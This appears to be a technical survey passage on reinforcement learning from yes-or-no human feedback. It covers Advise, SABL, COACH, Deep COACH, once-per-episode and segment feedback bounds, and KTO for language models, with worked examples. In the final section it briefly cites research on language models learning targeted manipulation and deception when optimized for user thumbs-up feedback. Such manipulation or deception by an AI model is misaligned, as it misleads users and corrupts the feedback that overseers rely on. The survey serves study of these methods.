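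Both studies stored a separate count for every action in every state. That doesn't work when the state is a camera image, because the agent will hardly ever see the same image twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts from the yes-or-no answers whether an action is right, and treats the truth behind each answer as unknown. In simulated tests, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

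### Human teachers and one-sided oracles

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers. They watched recorded games on two boards and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, so it was clear which move an answer referred to. The team set C to 0.7 for every volunteer and gave the finished set of answers to an agent that then played 1,000 games.

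People were better teachers than an oracle, although the researchers had expected them to be worse. On one board, the agents averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with the oracle and 462 with the volunteers. On the other, the scores were 354, 372 and 413. The oracle judged moves against one winning policy and rejected any that departed from it, including moves that would also have won. The volunteers accepted several ways of winning. Their advantage reflects this oracle's strictness as much as people's ability to teach, and an oracle that accepted every good move might well have beaten them. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the assumption that each state has one right action.

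On average, the volunteers gave no answer to 30 per cent of the moves. Cederborg and colleagues then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same games again, mirrored so that the volunteers wouldn't recognise them. The first group's answers were less useful (447 and 371 points) than the second group's (459 and 410).

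The agent did better when it treated silence as a yes, even when the feedback came from people who had learned that silence meant something bad. This may have more to do with the recorded moves than with what the volunteers meant by silence. The moves were mostly better than random ones, and an agent that counted every move as good also did better than one that counted every move as bad.

### Working out what silence means

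The meaning of silence depends on the trainer. Dog trainers who use treats but no punishment show disapproval by withholding a treat, while a strict supervisor may speak up only when something goes wrong. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built this difference into an algorithm called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*.

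SABL assumes that the trainer first decides whether the action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the trainer thinks it was right, they say yes, except that with probability μ₊ they stay silent. If they think it was wrong, they say no, except that with probability μ₋ they stay silent. The probability of silence is then

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a right action

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong action

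The trainer in the corridor praises steps to the right, which are correct, and ignores the others. With μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, silence has a probability of 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one. If the agent initially gives its step a 0.5 probability of being correct, a single silence lowers that to 0.18. If μ₊ = μ₋, silence is equally likely after correct and incorrect actions, so it carries no information. A spoken yes gives the same evidence whatever the trainer's habits, because its probability contains the factor 1 − μ₊ whether the action was correct or not, and the factor cancels.

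An agent seldom knows μ₊ and μ₋ in advance. An extended version, I-SABL, estimates them from the history of the session. If spoken answers have already settled the right action in some situations, the agent can check whether silence there tended to follow right or wrong actions. It then picks the action with the highest score in each situation:

score = α × (yeses − noes) + β × silences

Here α is positive, and β is positive if the trainer tends to be silent after right actions and negative if they tend to be silent after wrong ones. The guess about the right actions and the guess about the trainer affect each other, so the software repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

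Loftin and colleagues tested the two algorithms online by asking participants to teach an animated dog to run toward rats that came from twelve places around a field. In the first study, SABL reached a perfect policy in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for a learner that averaged numerical rewards and ignored silence, and 19 per cent for one that counted silence as zero. SABL used μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1 in this study, so its lead can't have come from interpreting silence. The lead may have come partly from SABL counting only the last key press for each rat, which let people correct a slip, while the other two learners added up all the presses.

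The second study, with experienced dog trainers, directly tested the value of interpreting silence. I-SABL reached a perfect policy in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. SABL did worse than in the first study, probably because dog trainers more often praise good actions and ignore bad ones. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, counted how often people gave each kind of feedback across both studies. In 125 of 227 sessions people mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, in 93 they usually responded to both, and in only 6 they mainly punished.

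These results make a good case for learning a trainer's habits, although only 71 of the 126 people in the first study and 26 of the 43 in the second finished training even one dog. The task was also easy in one respect, because each rat was a separate problem and no choice affected the next.

### Praise that depends on how good the agent is

Advise and SABL assume that an action is right or wrong regardless of which agent takes it. But parents judge a child's first wobbly steps by what the child could do before, and trainers may judge agents the same way. Feedback is *policy-dependent* if it changes with what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give this kind of feedback.

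Researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green ones. Each person watched the dog make the trip three times. On the first two trips, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw a mediocre dog that avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. On the third trip, every dog took the mediocre route. The researchers then compared people's responses to the first step of that trip, which was identical for everyone.

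On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response was 9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre one and −10.8 from those who had seen the good one. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. People responded on a slider like the one Ho and colleagues used, whereas yes-or-no feedback would record only the sign of each response. The same step tended to earn approval after bad behaviour and disapproval after mediocre or good behaviour.

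MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage of the action. Written out, this is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, and V(s) is the average of these values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. MacGlashan and colleagues show with three actions why the sign can flip. Suppose the actions have values of 1, 2 and 3, and that an agent takes its usual action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time.

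| What the agent usually does | V(s) | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 1.15 | −0.15 | +0.85 | +1.85 |
| Takes the best action | 2.85 | −1.85 | −0.85 | +0.15 |

A trainer who is used to a poor agent praises the middle action, while one who is used to a good agent criticizes it. The praise for the best action also shrinks from 1.85 to 0.15 as the agent adopts it. Trainers do tend to give less feedback as an agent improves, although they might be getting tired.

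The dog experiment only partly fits this account. A dog that takes the mediocre route for the third time is doing what it always does, so the advantage of its first step is zero. But people punished that dog, on average, at least as harshly as the dog that had got worse, perhaps because they were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of correction. The advantage seems to predict people's responses to improvement well, but it is less accurate when the behavior doesn't change.

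### How COACH uses the answers

MacGlashan and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic method, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned function that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic's estimates with the trainer's feedback.

The policy π depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return J rises fastest:

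∇J = average of Q(s, a) × ∇log π(a | s)

The average runs over the states and actions the agent meets. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, so the agent moves toward valuable actions. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) doesn't change the average. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so a push of equal strength on every action cancels out. The advantage can therefore take the place of Q, and if the trainer's feedback f equals the advantage on average, the agent can use it directly:

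θ ← θ + α × f × ∇log π(a | s)

In the corridor, each cell could have one adjustable number x, with the probability of stepping right equal to 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). At x = 0, the agent is equally likely to step left or right. With α = 1, a yes to a step right raises the probability of stepping right from 0.5 to 0.62, and a second yes raises it to 0.71. A no to a step left would also have raised it from 0.5 to 0.62. Silence counts as f = 0 and doesn't change the policy, so a satisfied trainer can stop answering.

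MacGlashan and colleagues show that the method reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback is the advantage. A yes or no gives only the advantage's sign, which is still enough to push the agent the right way in a single state. But when one change to the policy affects many states, the signs alone don't distinguish a serious mistake from a trivial one, and the guarantee no longer holds.

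### Two minutes with a robot

A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds needs some way to match answers to actions. Real-time COACH assumes a fixed delay, six steps or about 0.2 seconds in these tests, and also gives some credit to earlier actions through an *eligibility trace*. The trace e is a running sum in which older actions gradually fade:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a | s) for the action taken six steps ago

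θ ← θ + α × f × e

The fading factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, an action loses half its weight in a little under half a second. At 0.9999, this takes almost four minutes, so an answer applies to practically the whole session. The trainer had three buttons. The +1 and −1 buttons used the short trace. The +4 button used the long one, which gave the trainer another way to say yes, by approving of everything leading up to that moment.

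One of the researchers used these buttons to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Each took less than two minutes to teach. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it. For the fourth, the researcher taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away, and to do the same with a cylinder. When both objects were in the room, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the researcher used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and pressed +4 when it arrived. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball.

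TAMER, which learns to predict feedback, learned only the three simple behaviours. It tended to forget earlier training, and in one case it unlearned a behaviour because the trainer praised that behaviour. The trainer had first used many rapid presses, which the software added together, to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. When the trainer later pressed only once, the feedback was lower than TAMER predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for moving forward, and the robot drove off. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. Limiting the trainer to one yes per action would probably have prevented this problem in TAMER, because the prediction would never have risen so high.

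The robot tests show that COACH can work quickly on real hardware, but they are weak evidence that it is better in general. There was only one trainer, who knew the algorithm and deliberately used the teaching strategies it supports.

### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to a neural network that works from raw images in the video game Minecraft. Feedback was either −1 or 1, with 0 for silence, so the method was tested on true yes-or-no answers. As in Deep TAMER, the team first trained part of the network to compress images, using 10,000 of them.

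Deep COACH stores each answer with up to ten preceding steps and learns from these windows repeatedly. The agent also gets a bonus for keeping its action probabilities close to equal, so that a few answers are enough to change which action is most probable. It always takes the most probable action instead of choosing by chance. This departs from the theory, but a trainer can't sensibly judge an agent whose choices keep changing for no visible reason.

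Two of the researchers trained the agents on two tasks, with fewer than 100 answers and 10 to 15 minutes for each. The first task was to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned this reliably within a few episodes, though Deep TAMER needed many answers before its behaviour began to change. The original COACH, working from the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck on one action, and no amount of feedback could change it.

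The second task was to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned to patrol steadily, with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER stopped often and in some trials permanently forgot what it had learned. The ranking is tentative because there were only five trials of the first task and three of the second, and the trainers had designed one of the methods. The small number of answers used in training is more impressive than the ranking.

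Storing old answers fits poorly with the idea behind COACH. A trainer who said yes to a mediocre action when the agent was bad might now say no to it, but the agent keeps learning from the stored yes. Deep COACH adjusts for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but not for changes in the trainer's opinion. Arumugam and colleagues blame the lapses in the patrol on a few updates from stored experience, and outdated praise could have contributed.

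### When each reading fails

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three readings of feedback in a simulated grid where the agent had to walk around a row of forbidden cells. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, added up feedback as reward, while TAMER learned to predict it and COACH treated it as an advantage. Software gave each learner three kinds of feedback: points only for reaching the goal and for entering forbidden cells, approval of every correct step, and the advantage of each step over the learner's current policy. The team ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times.

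| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the result | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Failed with no trace, learned more slowly than Q-learning with a long one |
| Approval of each correct step | Did badly, because it avoided finishing | Learned best | Learned almost as well as TAMER |
| Advantage over current behaviour | Mostly floundered, and still did badly after 100 episodes in 14% of runs | Did very badly at first, and never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

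Each method did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for. COACH was the most flexible, learning something reasonable from all three kinds when it had a suitable trace. However, a program supplied the feedback as exact numbers, and the comparison left out Advise and SABL.

Their weaknesses follow from the formulas. Advise gives old and new answers equal weight, so if a trainer approves a stopgap action five times while the agent is still performing badly, the trainer must then reject it six times before the agent rates it more likely wrong than right. Shah and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight, which would help. Advise also treats repeated answers as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. At C = 0.8, five repetitions of the same mistake raise the agent's confidence in it to 99.9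 per cent.

SABL has trouble with trainers who stop praising an action because the agent has learned it. With the settings from the corridor example, five silences in a row outweigh three yeses, which lowers the agent's confidence in a correct action. COACH handles that case well because silence causes no update, but it needs a trainer who knows what the agent currently does. Someone who labels recordings of past play, as in FRESH, can say whether a move was good but not whether it was an improvement.

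Advise therefore suits feedback given after the event and slow tasks where each choice has a recognisable right answer. COACH suits a trainer who watches one agent live and raises their standards as it improves. Zhang and colleagues warn that the type of feedback can vary between tasks and trainers, and suggest methods that infer the type. A designer can also reduce the uncertainty beforehand by telling trainers to judge either whether an action was right or whether it was better than before. Such instructions need testing, since Cederborg and colleagues got less useful answers from people after telling them that silence would count as approval.

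## One yes or no for a whole episode

The methods described so far need answers about single actions or the last few seconds of behavior. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a trainer who judges only the result, such as whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes. In their setting, the agent acts for H steps, the trainer answers yes or no once, and then a new episode begins.

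### A formula for the trainer

With so little feedback, the agent has to assume something about how the answers relate to its behaviour. Chatterji and colleagues use a *logistic model*. The software first turns a trajectory τ into a list φ(τ) of d numbers, its features. A list of weights w, which the agent doesn't know, sets how much each feature matters to the trainer:

P(yes) = μ(w · φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

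The function μ is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve. It equals 0.5 when the weighted total is 0, and approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones.

Suppose every episode in the corridor lasts four steps, and the features are the number of steps right, with a weight of 1, and the number of steps left, with a weight of −1. Four steps right give a total of 4 and get a yes 98 per cent of the time. If one of the steps is to the left, the total falls to 2 and the chance of a yes to 88 per cent. If two are, they fall to 0 and 50 per cent. A more detailed description of the episode has one feature for every combination of state, action and time. It can represent a trainer who cares more about some steps than others, but the agent has many more weights to learn.

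### Fit, add a bonus and plan

Before each episode, the agent fits the weights by *logistic regression*, which finds the weights that make the past answers most probable, with a penalty for large weights. It also uses its records to estimate the probability that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. If the action has led to a certain next state seven times out of ten, the estimate is 0.7.

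The agent then raises its estimated chance of a yes for each trajectory by a bonus for uncertainty, up to a maximum of 1:

bonus = √κ × β × √(φ(τ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(τ))

The matrix Σ accumulates the features of past trajectories, so the last factor is small for trajectories that resemble earlier ones and large for unfamiliar ones. The safety margin β grows slowly with the number of episodes, and κ measures how flat the sigmoid can get. A second bonus covers uncertainty about the environment and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state.

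Finally, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected sum of estimate and bonuses. The agent does well if this optimism was justified. Otherwise, it learns about a kind of run it knew little about, and the bonus for such runs shrinks.

Chatterji and colleagues measure success by *regret*, which here means the expected number of yeses the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy. They prove that, with high probability,

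regret ≤ Õ([H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + B√B)] √N + (H + S)HSA)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, B is a known limit on the size of the weights, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first two terms in the square brackets come mainly from having to learn the environment, and the third from having to learn the trainer. Because the total loss grows as √N, the average loss per episode shrinks as 1/√N, so running four times as many episodes halves it.

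This proves that an agent can learn from one bit per episode, but the guarantee is very loose. The detailed description of the four-step corridor has 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 features, so d³ is 64,000. Even with κ at its smallest possible value of 4, the bound exceeds the number of episodes until N reaches about 650 billion. An agent can lose at most one yes per episode, so the bound is uninformative until then. A real agent would probably learn the corridor far sooner.

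### Why the best action can depend on the past

The planning step is also hard to compute because the best policy may depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Suppose an agent has one choice left. A safe action adds nothing to its total, while a risky one is equally likely to add 2 or subtract 2.5.

| Total so far | Chance of a yes after the safe action | Chance of a yes after the risky action |
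|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 81% |
| −3 | 5% | 14% |

The agent may be in the same state in both rows, but it should play safe in the first and gamble in the second. The sigmoid is nearly flat above a total of 3, so a gain raises its output only a little, while a loss can lower it a lot. At −3 the reverse is true. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for the same reason.

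A policy that looks only at the current state can't make both choices, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Chatterji and colleagues therefore offer a second algorithm that runs in reasonable time. It assumes that each step contributes separately to the features and that the agent can reach every kind of feature. It explores in episode t with probability 1/∛t, which is one in ten at episode 1,000. Regret over N episodes grows as N^(2/3), so halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes instead of four times as many.

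### Splitting the episode into segments

A trainer could also answer a few times per episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies how much this helps. An episode of H steps is divided into m segments of equal length, and the trainer says yes or no after each one. The trainer therefore judges the whole episode at once when m = 1 and each step separately when m = H. Every step has a hidden reward between −r and r, and the chance of a yes is the sigmoid of the segment's total reward.

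Their algorithm, SegBiTS, also fits the hidden rewards by logistic regression. It then adds random noise to the fitted rewards instead of a bonus, with more noise where there is less evidence, and plans as if the noisy rewards were true. This technique, *Thompson sampling*, also makes the agent explore where its reward estimates are uncertain. Planning is easy because SegBiTS aims for the highest total reward, not the most yeses, so the best policy needs only the current state and the time.

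The upper bound on its regret contains the factor

exp(Hr / (2m))

For an episode of 20 steps with rewards of at most 0.5, this factor is about 148 for one segment, 2.7 for five and 1.6 for ten. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with almost the same exponential factor, so no algorithm can avoid it in the hardest cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) closed the remaining gap in the exponent and extended the results to environments with too many states to list.

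The factor comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Suppose a perfect run earns 0.5 at each of its 20 steps, for a total of 10, and one mistake turns a 0.5 into −0.5. If the trainer judges whole runs, a perfect run gets a no about once in 22,000 times and a run with one mistake about once in 8,100, so the agent gets almost nothing but yeses either way. If the trainer instead judges ten segments of two steps each, the same mistake lowers the chance of a yes for its segment from 73 to 50 per cent, a difference that a few dozen answers can reveal. The same problem occurs at the other end of the curve, where an agent that does everything badly gets almost only noes.

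The number of answers needed to detect a small difference grows as one over the slope of the sigmoid, or roughly as exp(Hr/m) when the total is large. Regret grows with the square root of that number, which explains the 2 in the exponent.

Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated task with nine states, five actions and 100 steps per episode, again with rewards of up to 0.5. Over 30,000 episodes, regret rose very steeply as the number of segments fell from 20 to one. The factor in the bound is 3.5 with 20 segments and 72 billion with one.

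### How many questions to ask

More segments mean more work for the trainer, so the exponential factor alone doesn't settle how many to use. Liu and colleagues' lower bound after K episodes is proportional to

exp(Hr / (2m)) × d × √(Km)

The √m appears because every answer in the model has the same kind of randomness, however long the segment. One answer about four steps can therefore provide more information than four answers about single steps, as long as the total stays on the steep part of the curve.

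In a simulator, episodes are easy to generate but the trainer's answers are scarce, so it makes sense to compare schedules with the same number of answers, Q = Km. The average loss per episode is then proportional to m × exp(Hr/(2m)) / √Q. For the 20-step example, the relative losses are as follows.

| Segments | Exponential factor | Loss for the same number of episodes | Loss for the same number of answers |
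|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 25.7 |

With a fixed number of answers, the loss is smallest at m = Hr/2, which is five segments here. A perfect segment then has a total of 2 and gets a yes 88 per cent of the time. These figures describe the hardest cases and leave out constants, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a designer whose trainer approves of nearly every run should ask about shorter segments, and that asking about every step would waste much of the trainer's time.

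Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose segments of different lengths. Each segment adds a term to the bound that grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment can outweigh the benefit of several short ones. In the 20-step example, two segments of 10 steps give a factor of about 17, while segments of 18 and 2 steps give about 90. Equal segments minimise the bound, and they also did best in simulations with four and six segments. It is still an open problem whether a better algorithm could gain from unequal segments. One reason to try them with human trainers is that, as Du and colleagues point out, a person judging a drive can concentrate on one manoeuvre at a time, such as crossing an intersection or parking. Manoeuvres differ in length, so segments that match them would too.

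### Why numerical totals behave differently

Both teams also studied a trainer who reports the total reward of each segment as a number, with some random error for each step. With this kind of feedback, dividing an episode into more segments hardly helps. Du and colleagues' upper bound on regret grows as SA√(HK) and their lower bound as √(SAHK), and the number of segments appears only in a logarithm.

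The agent's performance depends on the total reward for the whole episode. If the error in each step's reward has a variance of 1, the error in a 20-step total has a variance of 20, whether the agent receives the total as one number or adds up 20 separate ones. Splitting the episode into shorter segments provides more numbers, but each covers less of the episode, and the two effects cancel. With yes-or-no answers, however, splitting preserves more information, because a yes or no discards most of the information in a very high or very low total, and shorter segments have smaller totals. A person's mark out of ten probably falls between the two cases, since it also has a highest and a lowest value.

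### The most yeses or the most reward

Chatterji and colleagues look for the policy most likely to get a yes, while Du and colleagues infer the reward behind the trainer's answers and then maximise it. If the environment is deterministic and the trainer judges whole episodes, both goals lead to the same episode, because a higher total reward always means a higher chance of a yes.

Maximising reward and maximising yeses can lead to different choices when outcomes depend on chance. The risky action in the earlier table loses 0.25 on average, so an agent that maximises reward never takes it, while one that maximises yeses takes it when it is behind. Maximising reward can also favour the riskier policy. Suppose one policy always earns a total of 4, and another earns 20 four times out of five and −10 otherwise. The first gets a yes 98 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, but the second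 earns 14 on average.

The flat ends of the sigmoid also make it hard to distinguish totals of 9 and 10, which matters if the goal is to maximise reward. It matters much less if the goal is to maximise yeses, because choosing the worse run loses only about one yes in 13,000. Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, prove a similar result for *bandits*, which are problems with a single choice per episode. In the most favourable cases, regret over T rounds grows as d√(T/κ), so it is smaller when the curve is flatter. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) extends the result to feedback with more than two possible answers.

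When a customer gives the answer and the aim is to satisfy that customer, maximizing the chance of a yes is the natural goal, but it is a poor one when some failures are much more serious than others. A robot that breaks a plate and one that starts a fire both get a no, so an agent that maximizes the chance of a yes has almost no reason to prefer breaking the plate. The hidden reward could in principle separate the two, but very bad totals lie on the flat part of the curve, where the answers provide the least evidence about them, so a designer who cares about rare disasters needs another signal for them.

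Regret may be the wrong measure for training in a simulator, where a failed episode only wastes time. For logistic bandits, *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) instead studies *simple regret*, which measures only how far the final choice falls short of the best one.

### When every step has to go right

A weighted sum lets a good step make up for a bad one, but in many tasks that isn't possible. One false step invalidates a proof, for example. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares the two situations for an agent that learns from recorded episodes with one label each.

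If the label equals the total reward on average, the agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The best known lower bound when every step has its own reward is H³/ε². Using one label for the whole episode therefore requires about H times as many episodes, which is tolerable for short tasks.

If a yes requires every step to succeed, the number of episodes needed can grow as 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, Ren and Xie's bound implies that an agent may need more than 260,000 recorded runs to come within an eighth of the best success rate. This holds even if each correct choice appears in at least half of the runs, because hardly any run contains all 20. The corridor trainer who approves only of the direct route creates the same problem on a small scale.

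Answers about individual steps would help, but adding them up changes the goal from getting every step right to getting as many right as possible. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is correct 99 per cent of the time. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37 per cent of the time. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to requiring every step to be correct.

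Emadi also shows why early steps are the hardest to judge from a final answer. Later steps can repair a mistake or spoil good work, so the evidence about an early step shrinks by some factor η, between 0 and 1, with each step that follows. With n answers, the agent can evaluate steps up to about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end, where Δ² measures how much a good and a bad version of the step differ right after it. For Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a million answers reach back about 110 steps. A thousand answers, a more realistic number for one person, reach back 44 steps, or only 13 if η is 0.7. A simulator can replay an episode many times from the same point, but the outcomes of such replays tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of replays is worth at most ten independent ones. Answers along the way work better, and if every step blurs the evidence equally, even spacing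 is again best.

An agent that collects its own episodes can sometimes avoid these problems. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for which the number of episodes needed grows only as H³/ε², multiplied by measures of how varied the environment is and how complicated the possible rewards are. They also construct a two-step task in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features if the agent is told only the outcome, but roughly with the square of the number of features if it is told each step's reward. Their algorithm fits the rewards and the values of states together. They warn that an agent that fits a reward model before deciding what to explore can get stuck in a region that never yields the evidence to correct the model.

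### Where real trainers depart from the model

The logistic model assumes fixed weights. If the trainer's standards shift with the agent's behaviour, as they did in MacGlashan and colleagues' dog experiment, the fitted weights average over standards the trainer no longer holds. Discounting older answers would help, as with Advise, but the regret bounds above don't cover that change.

The model also assumes that the features include everything the trainer reacts to. If a trainer dislikes jerky movements and the features record only positions, the agent will attribute the noes to something else. Adding features reduces this risk but slows learning, as the d³ in the first bound shows.

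Third, the model assumes that the randomness in each answer is independent of the others, so, like Advise, it doesn't account for a person who repeats the same mistake. People may also judge long segments less reliably than short ones because they forget the beginning or judge mainly by the end. In that case, the best number of segments would be higher than the table above suggests.

A trainer's general tendency to say yes does less harm. In Du and colleagues' model, it acts like a small extra reward at every step. Because all episodes in the model have the same length, every policy gains equally and the best one stays the same. But if episodes end when the agent reaches a goal, the extra reward favours longer runs, similar to the loops that Knox and Stone found.

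The largest gap is in the number of answers. The experiments by Du et al. and Liu et al. used simulated answers that followed the logistic formula. Thirty thousand episodes with five segments each would require 150,000 answers. One person would need about 180 hours to give that many at 14 ratings a minute, the rate White et al. measured for clips of one or two seconds.

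## Training language-model agents on thumbs up and thumbs down

A person who taps thumbs up in a chatbot is judging one answer to one prompt. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies generally get free feedback in this form rather than as a choice between two answers to the same prompt. This rules out some common ways of training language models, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs both a preferred and a rejected answer because it makes the first more probable relative to the second.

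For a language model, the state is the conversation so far, x, and the whole answer, y, can count as a single action. The model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole answer. The designer needs a rule that turns each thumbs up or thumbs down into a change in that probability.

### KTO's implied reward

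Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed such a rule, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model π_ref, and defines an *implied reward*:

r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The implied reward is 0 if training hasn't changed the probability of the answer, 0.69 if the probability has doubled and −0.69 if it has halved.

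The name comes from the standard way of training language models on a reward r*. The designer maximises the average reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. The best policy for this goal is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r*(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

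β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = r*(x, y) − β log Z(x)

In a fully trained model, the log-ratio therefore equals the reward, apart from a scale factor and a constant shared by all answers to the same prompt. So a designer can skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly to give liked answers high log-ratios and disliked answers low ones.

KTO also needs a standard for what counts as high. It borrows one from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the answers the model currently gives, which equals the KL divergence. The value of a labelled answer is

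v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a thumbs up

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a thumbs down

where σ is the sigmoid, and λ_D and λ_U are separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Here β sets how quickly the curve flattens. The loss is the average of λ − v over all the labelled answers, with λ_D or λ_U as λ, and training makes it as small as possible.

Computing z₀ exactly would require many fresh answers, which are slow to generate. The software instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and uses 0 if the average is negative.

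### One update by hand

The loss leads to the following update for each labelled answer, with a plus for a thumbs up and a minus for a thumbs down:

θ ← θ ± α × λ × β × σ(1 − σ) × ∇log π(y | x)

Here σ is short for σ(β(r − z₀)). Apart from the factors in the middle, this is COACH's update with feedback of +1 or −1.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in three ways, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. The model has one adjustable score per answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. One user likes A and another dislikes B. Training has not started, so r and z₀ are 0, σ is 0.5 and σ(1 − σ) is 0.25. With β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and a step size α of 10, chosen large to make the change visible, each label has a strength of 0.25.

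The thumbs up adds 0.167 to A's score and takes 0.083 each from B's and C's. The thumbs down takes 0.167 from B's score and adds 0.083 each to A's and C's. In total, A gains 0.25, B loses 0.25 and C stays the same.

| Answer | Label | Probability before | Probability after | Implied reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Thumbs up | 0.333 | 0.419 | 0.23 |
| B | Thumbs down | 0.333 | 0.254 | −0.27 |
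| C | None | 0.333 | 0.326 | −0.02 |

The reference point is now 0.02, the average of the implied rewards weighted by the new probabilities.

The factor σ(1 − σ) matters more for long answers, whose implied rewards can be large. If each token in a 100-token answer has become 35 per cent more likely, the implied reward is about 30. With z₀ near 0, another thumbs up then has only 18 per cent of its original effect. The effect is equally small at −30, when the model has become much less likely to give an answer that somebody liked. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since a thumbs up for an answer that has become so improbable may be a mistake. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

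### Unequal numbers and missing pairs

Users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the total weight of the liked answers (λ_D times their number) is between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones (λ_U times their number). With 900 thumbs up and 100 thumbs down, if λ_D stays at 1, λ_U would be between 6 and 9. They suggest giving the disliked answers more total weight when avoiding bad output matters most, for example to prevent abusive language.

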